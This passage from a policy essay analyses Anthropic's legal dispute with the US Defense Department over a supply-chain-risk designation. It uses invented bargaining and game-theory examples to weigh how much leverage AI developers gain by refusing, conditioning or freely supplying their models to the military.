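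The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the older law's narrower definition. They were also reviewing a single exclusion, while she was reviewing the president's order and the boycott as well. The majority and Judge Lin do disagree about motive. The majority contrasted Anthropic's refusal with its support for regulation, but Judge Lin's finding was mostly about Anthropic's public criticism of the Department during the dispute. The Department relied on Michael's memo for both designations, and his complaint about the press makes her account of the motive more convincing.

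### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the majority's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. It also says the decision conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit rulings. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees with Anthropic about the statute, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

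As of 20 November, the full court had apparently not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Before the September ruling, fifteen groups of outsiders, among them former judges and retired military officers, filed briefs supporting Anthropic, and one person filed for the Department. These filings are better evidence of how many people the precedent worries than of who is right on the statute. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the 2018 designation will stay in force and keep Claude out of the Department's systems.

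### What the rulings mean for each choice

A developer that has never supplied the military is probably safer from a designation than one that has supplied it but set limits. The Department's reasons for distrusting Anthropic came from working with it: the contract terms, the new versions, and an executive's question about the capture of Maduro. A developer that refuses entirely gives the Department none of these reasons and has no defence revenue to lose.

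A developer that refuses military customers isn't completely out of reach of the 2018 law, which also covers products that contractors build into the Department's systems. If a contractor used an image generator from Black Forest Labs, which bans military use, the Department could in theory exclude it. That would do Black Forest Labs little harm, since the exclusion would only enforce the company's own policy. A boycott like the one Hegseth announced would hurt far more, and Judge Lin's ruling is the main protection against that. Compulsion is a greater danger for a refuser whose model is much better than its rivals' models, because the government could not get that model by offering a contract.

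Supplying the military with limits on use now carries the most risk for developers. The Department accepted Anthropic's limits and later treated them as a threat. Under the majority's reading, OpenAI may be even more exposed than Anthropic, because it says it controls filters that could block a lawful request, which looks much like denying a function. The Department has so far chosen not to object. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain. If the ruling stands, a cautious developer has a good reason never to start supplying the military, an outcome the Department is unlikely to want.

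Unconditional supply is the safest choice for now, but agreeing to the Department's terms may not protect a supplier that later falls out with it. Government lawyers told Judge Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of what the contract allowed. She concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped the penalties just by accepting the Department's terms. A different Secretary could suspect xAI or Google of the same thing.

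### Compared with the draft

Conscientious objectors to the draft had a statutory exemption, and their sincerity mattered a great deal. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the company meant well but held that its good intentions made no difference. Congress has written no exemption for AI developers with moral objections, so Anthropic has had to rely on arguments about free speech, fair procedure and the wording of procurement laws.

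A company that refuses military work needs less protection than a draftee only if the government responds just by buying elsewhere. Hegseth's post went further and warned thousands of private firms not to deal with Anthropic at all, whereas alternative service gave exempted objectors civilian work. If a president used the Defense Production Act to force a developer to supply the military, the developer would be compelled like a draftee but would have no exemption for conscientious objection.

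## How much each choice changes what militaries do

The D.C. Circuit's September ruling keeps Claude out of the Department's systems, so for now Anthropic can't shape military AI by setting terms for its own model. A developer has other ways to do it. Safety leverage comes from five sources:

- Information about use. A developer that knows what a military does with its model can notice misuse and correct faults.
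- Advice that the military heeds. The developer knows where its model fails, and the military can plan around those failures if it listens.
- The threat to withdraw. A military that would miss the product has a reason to put up with a limit.
- Public example. One developer's stand shows employees, rivals and legislators what a developer can ask for.
- Coordination among suppliers. A military can't get round a limit by changing supplier if every supplier insists on it.

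| Source | Full refusal | Conditional participation | Unconditional supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about use | Only what is public | Some, if the contract provides it | Some, if the contract provides it |
| Advice | From outside | From inside, until relations sour | From inside |
| Threat to withdraw | Already used | Kept | Mostly given up |
| Public example | Strong | Strong if the limits are public | Makes the clause look normal |
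| Coordination | Can join a general refusal | Can hold out for a shared limit | Undercuts suppliers that hold out |

A developer that supplies a military may learn very little about how its model is used. The Department used Claude mainly through Palantir, as Mathews (2026) reported in Fortune, and Anthropic couldn't read the prompts. OpenAI probably sees more because it runs its own servers and has cleared staff working with the Department. How much a supplier can see depends on how it delivers the model, and hardly at all on whether it sets limits.

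The effect of advice is harder to assess. The 2025 contracts paid four developers to forecast risks, but some of the briefings were classified, and outsiders can't tell whether any forecast changed a decision. In one documented case, Hegseth accepted that Amodei's concerns were understandable but still set a deadline for dropping the limits.

### What a threat to withdraw is worth

If a supplier leaves, the customer loses whatever the product did better than the next best one, and it has to pay to change over:

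worth of the threat = gain over the next best product + cost of switching

A customer that looks only at its own costs will accept a limit if living with the limit costs less than this.

Take an army that uses developer A's model. All the numbers here are invented, in millions of dollars for the coming year.

| | Value of A's model | Value of next best | Gain | Cost of switching | Worth of the threat |
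|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| One year later | 110 | 90 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Two years later | 120 | 115 | 5 | 25 | 30 |

Suppose A's limit costs the army 50 a year, because the army has to do some jobs another way and pay lawyers to interpret the rule. The army accepts the limit at first and still accepts it a year later, though it gains less from the deal. After two years it refuses because A has lost the lead that gave it bargaining power, even though A's model is better than ever and the limit hasn't changed.

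The army can also speed this up by installing a rival's model next to A's. Say it spends 15 on this in the second year, which cuts the cost of switching from 50 to 5. Leaving A would then cost 40, made up of 20 in lost performance, 5 for the switch and the 15 already spent. That is less than the limit costs, so the army leaves a year earlier.

A supplier that makes it easier for the army to switch weakens its threat in the same way. Amodei promised a smooth handover so that soldiers wouldn't lose "important tools in the middle of major combat operations", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). If A made a similar promise after one year and it cut the cost of switching from 50 to 20, A's threat would be worth 40 and the army would reject the limit. Leaving soldiers without those tools would give a supplier more leverage, but no decent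 supplier should want to gain it that way.

This calculation leaves out whether the supplier would actually leave. Anthropic estimated that the government's penalties could cost it many times the value of its 2025 contract. Penalties like these make leaving so expensive for a supplier that the next threat to leave is harder to believe, even though the Department would lose just as much if the supplier left.

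The model fits the broad course of the dispute. The Department tolerated Anthropic's limits while Claude was the only large language model on its classified networks, and opposed them when rivals were, by one official's account, "just behind".

The view that developers' limits change little fits February 2026 less well. More than a week before the deadline, a senior defence official told Axios that disentangling Anthropic's tools would be "an enormous pain in the ass", and that the company would "pay a price" for forcing the Department to do it. Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes this in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* as evidence of retaliation. It also shows that officials expected switching to be disruptive. The Department still chose to switch, although officials had told OpenAI that they had no plans for mass domestic surveillance.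 If the limits would have stopped so little, it is unclear why the Department accepted so much disruption to remove them.

Precedent is the most likely explanation, because a concession to Anthropic would have encouraged every other supplier to ask for one. Hegseth's complaint about "veto power" suggests that he was thinking of all of them. Anger probably played a part too, and a comparison of gains and losses would leave that out.

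### Two suppliers and one limit

Now suppose A and B both supply the army, and both want it to accept the same limit. Each can hold out for the limit or yield. The invented scores below combine each company's profit with the value it places on having the limit in force.

| | B holds | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | A 100, B 100 | A 0, B 90 |
| A yields | A 90, B 0 | A 60, B 60 |

If both companies hold to the limit, the army has no other supplier and accepts it. If only one holds, the army drops that company and gives all the work to the other. A does better by holding if B holds (100 against 90) and better by yielding if B yields (60 against 0), and the same is true for B. Both companies prefer the limit but may still both yield. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other.

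If *p* is the chance that B holds, A can expect 100*p* from holding and 90*p* + 60(1 − *p*) from yielding, so holding is better only when *p* is more than 6/7, or about 86%. If the army also punishes a lone holdout, leaving that company with −60 instead of 0, A needs to be about 92% sure that B will hold. Punishing one supplier therefore discourages the others before they have refused anything. If winning all the work were worth more than 100, A would do better by yielding whatever B did, and only a rule that bound both companies would help, however much they trusted each other.

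The Department negotiated in a way that made trust difficult. Axios reported in February that it was pressing four developers at once to accept "all lawful purposes". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised its concerns. Three days later, OpenAI announced red lines on the same two subjects as Anthropic's. The two companies might have got more from the Department if each had known what the other would insist on, although OpenAI would also have had to want wording as strict as Anthropic's.

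OpenAI tried something like coordination after the fact. It says it asked the Department to offer the same terms to every AI lab and to try to settle with Anthropic. Google's contract two months later has looser terms, requiring Google to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Either the Department didn't offer Google OpenAI's terms, or Google didn't accept them.

Most of the defence industry said almost nothing in public when Hegseth announced his boycott. Duffy criticises Boeing, Lockheed, Palantir, Amazon and Google for this, and says they acquiesced in a precedent that the government will eventually use against them. Some of the industry spoke up later in court briefs, but a developer deciding in early March whether to hold out would have seen mostly silence and concluded that it would be alone.

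The two-company example leaves out models that anyone can download, which the army may be able to run instead. A joint refusal works only while those models are clearly worse than the companies' own. Similarly, when the drug makers all refused to supply prisons, the prisons could still buy from small pharmacies that mixed their own drugs.

### How long it took to replace Claude

On 27 February, President Trump gave the Department six months to remove Anthropic's products. In a memo on 5 March, its chief information officer told every part of the Department to do so within 180 days, by 1 September.

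Civilian agencies were much quicker to drop Claude. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. Their staff mostly used it as a separate tool, whereas Palantir had built it into its own software for the classified systems, so changing the model there meant rebuilding part of the product and having it approved again. Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026) reported that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said on 12 March that its products "are integrated with Anthropic" and would probably work with other models in future.

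On 10 September Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He told reporters that the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved "months ago". Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television on 11 October that Claude had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The move therefore took about seven months, or at most seven and a half, instead of the planned six.

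The replacements include models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar said people building applications on the platform choose among them. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either.

Michael led the Department's side of the dispute, and Sankar's company sells the platform, so both had reasons to say that the change went well. Neither gave measurements, and outsiders can't check because Maven runs on classified networks. The complaint from the official who worked twelve times faster at home with Claude doesn't settle the matter either. According to Vincent, the official blamed being unable to connect GenAI.mil to email or build agents on it, not the quality of the models.

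If Michael and Sankar are broadly right, Claude's lead was small by the summer, and Anthropic's leverage in February came mostly from the trouble of switching models. Michael said that depending on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", and the Department now keeps several. No supplier will have as much leverage over the Department again unless its model pulls well ahead of the others.

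### The talks over Mythos

Anthropic's model did pull ahead in one field, cybersecurity, at least for a while. On 7 April, five weeks after the break, the company announced Mythos, which it offered to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand, and later gave government partners access. It also spent its own money helping national security customers secure critical software. On 17 April Amodei and White House officials discussed working together, in talks Anthropic called "productive and constructive".

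The government was undecided about using Mythos. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, reported that by June agencies were pressing for the model but the White House had not told them whether they could use it. Judge Lin noted on 27 August that officials were still discussing collaboration on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts". Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reports that a few days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said, "We trust Anthropic," and that Michael replied on X the next day that the company was still a designated supply chain risk. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation three weeks after that, and it is unclear whether the talks continued after the ruling.

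This is roughly what the bargaining model predicts when a supplier regains its lead. Anthropic had no defence contract but kept channels for information and advice because officials wanted its product. But there is no sign that the talks restored its two limits for the military. Lutnick explained his trust by saying, "They've done what we asked," which suggests that influence went both ways.

### After the refusal, or because of it

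OpenAI's ban on deliberately tracking Americans is the change that Anthropic's refusal is most likely to have caused. The ban came three days after the break and covered an issue over which Anthropic had walked away. Scientific American says OpenAI hastily added "the very surveillance guardrails that Anthropic advocated". OpenAI's critics knew to ask for this limit because Anthropic had just publicly refused to give it up.

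*OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) cites sources who told Axios on 3 March that the Department had not yet formally signed the revision. In September, an OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the company's red lines. xAI is not known to have later received a similar concession, and Google got only a statement of what its system "should not" do.

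Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" wording for all AI contracts on 9 January, seven weeks before Anthropic's deadline, so Anthropic's refusal can't have caused that change. The refusal may have contributed to President Trump's June memorandum against suppliers that block or disable AI systems, because the Department said Anthropic might do something very similar. It may therefore have left other developers with less room to set limits than they had before.

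The military's use of AI seems to have changed little. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. He meant this as reassurance, arguing that targeting is a process and that AI doesn't pick the targets, but it leaves about 14 seconds per strike. Other people presumably review the plan. If they don't, one person can hardly be exercising much judgement. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have affected this use, and the models that replaced Claude now do the same work.

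Fully autonomous weapons don't depend on Anthropic either. The Intercept mentions a *New York Times* report from August on drones that already operate without human control, using machine-learning software on Nvidia chips. An army that wants such drones can use smaller, specialised programs instead of a chatbot. It is hard to name an operation that the two limits stopped. If they prevented anything, it was probably some analysis of bought data that the Department would have kept secret anyway.

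Congress did pay more attention. Just before the deadline, four senators who help write the Pentagon's budget sent both sides a letter asking them to keep talking. They were the chair and the senior opposition member of the Armed Services Committee and the top defence appropriators of both parties. The six Senate bills on military AI followed within four months. Duffy thought the letter was far too little from a body that can hold hearings, demand information and pass laws.

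The refusal clearly prompted the letter, which was about it. The bills are harder to attribute, because the war in Iran began within hours of the break and the strike that killed the schoolchildren came on its first day. Senators might well have written bills about AI in war even if Anthropic had signed. The dispute probably did most to shape the public argument, by giving people two specific practices to support or oppose, whereas a war on its own tends to raise more general questions.

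### The case against each choice

Critics of full refusal say that a company that doesn't work with the military knows nothing about what happens there. They say it can't warn of a fault in a system it hasn't seen, and it has no contract to withdraw from. They usually cite the growth of Project Maven after Google left.

Refusers can reply that suppliers don't see much either. Amodei's company was supplying the Department, and he still didn't know whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the school. An outsider can also criticise military AI publicly without risking a customer or breaking a confidentiality clause. This is a good reply to the argument that suppliers are better informed, but refusers are still less able to give advice, because an officer who wants to know why a model keeps mistaking lorries for missile launchers will ask the company that made it.

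Critics of supplying with limits argue that the customer will either replace the supplier or pressure it into dropping its limits. Both happened to Anthropic. The company had agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions before the Department replaced it, and those two caused the dispute. OpenAI went from a general ban on military use to "all lawful purposes" in just over two years.

A defender of limits would say that a rule works for as long as it lasts. Anthropic's two bans were in force for about two years, and the company kept them under a threat that few others would have resisted. When Anthropic lost, the Department had to spend about seven months on a move it had called painful, and OpenAI came under pressure to add a ban of its own. The weakness in this defence is that the bans seem to have hindered the Department little while they lasted. A limit is tested only when the customer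 badly wants to do what it forbids, and by then the supplier may no longer be ahead of its competitors.

The objection to unconditional supply is that a company that has agreed to every lawful use has nothing left to bargain with. Duffy argues that even OpenAI can force the government to keep its word only by walking away, and that the Department has just shown what it does to a company that tries. A supplier with no limits is in a weaker position still, because no lawful use would breach its contract and give it a reason to leave.

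A supplier that has given up its veto would answer that the Department listens to companies it trusts. The supplier can suggest better tests, build in a pause before a strike, or decline the next contract, as Google did when it left the drone-swarm contest without penalty. Its advice may have more influence than that of a vendor that is always threatening to use its veto.

This is plausible, and Anduril's operator-approved drones are perhaps an example, though Anduril and the military already agreed about those. The reply would be much stronger if one of the unconditional suppliers could point to a case in which it persuaded the Department not to do something dangerous. Any such case may be classified, but these companies have readily publicised their contracts and would have good reason to publicise a success like that too.
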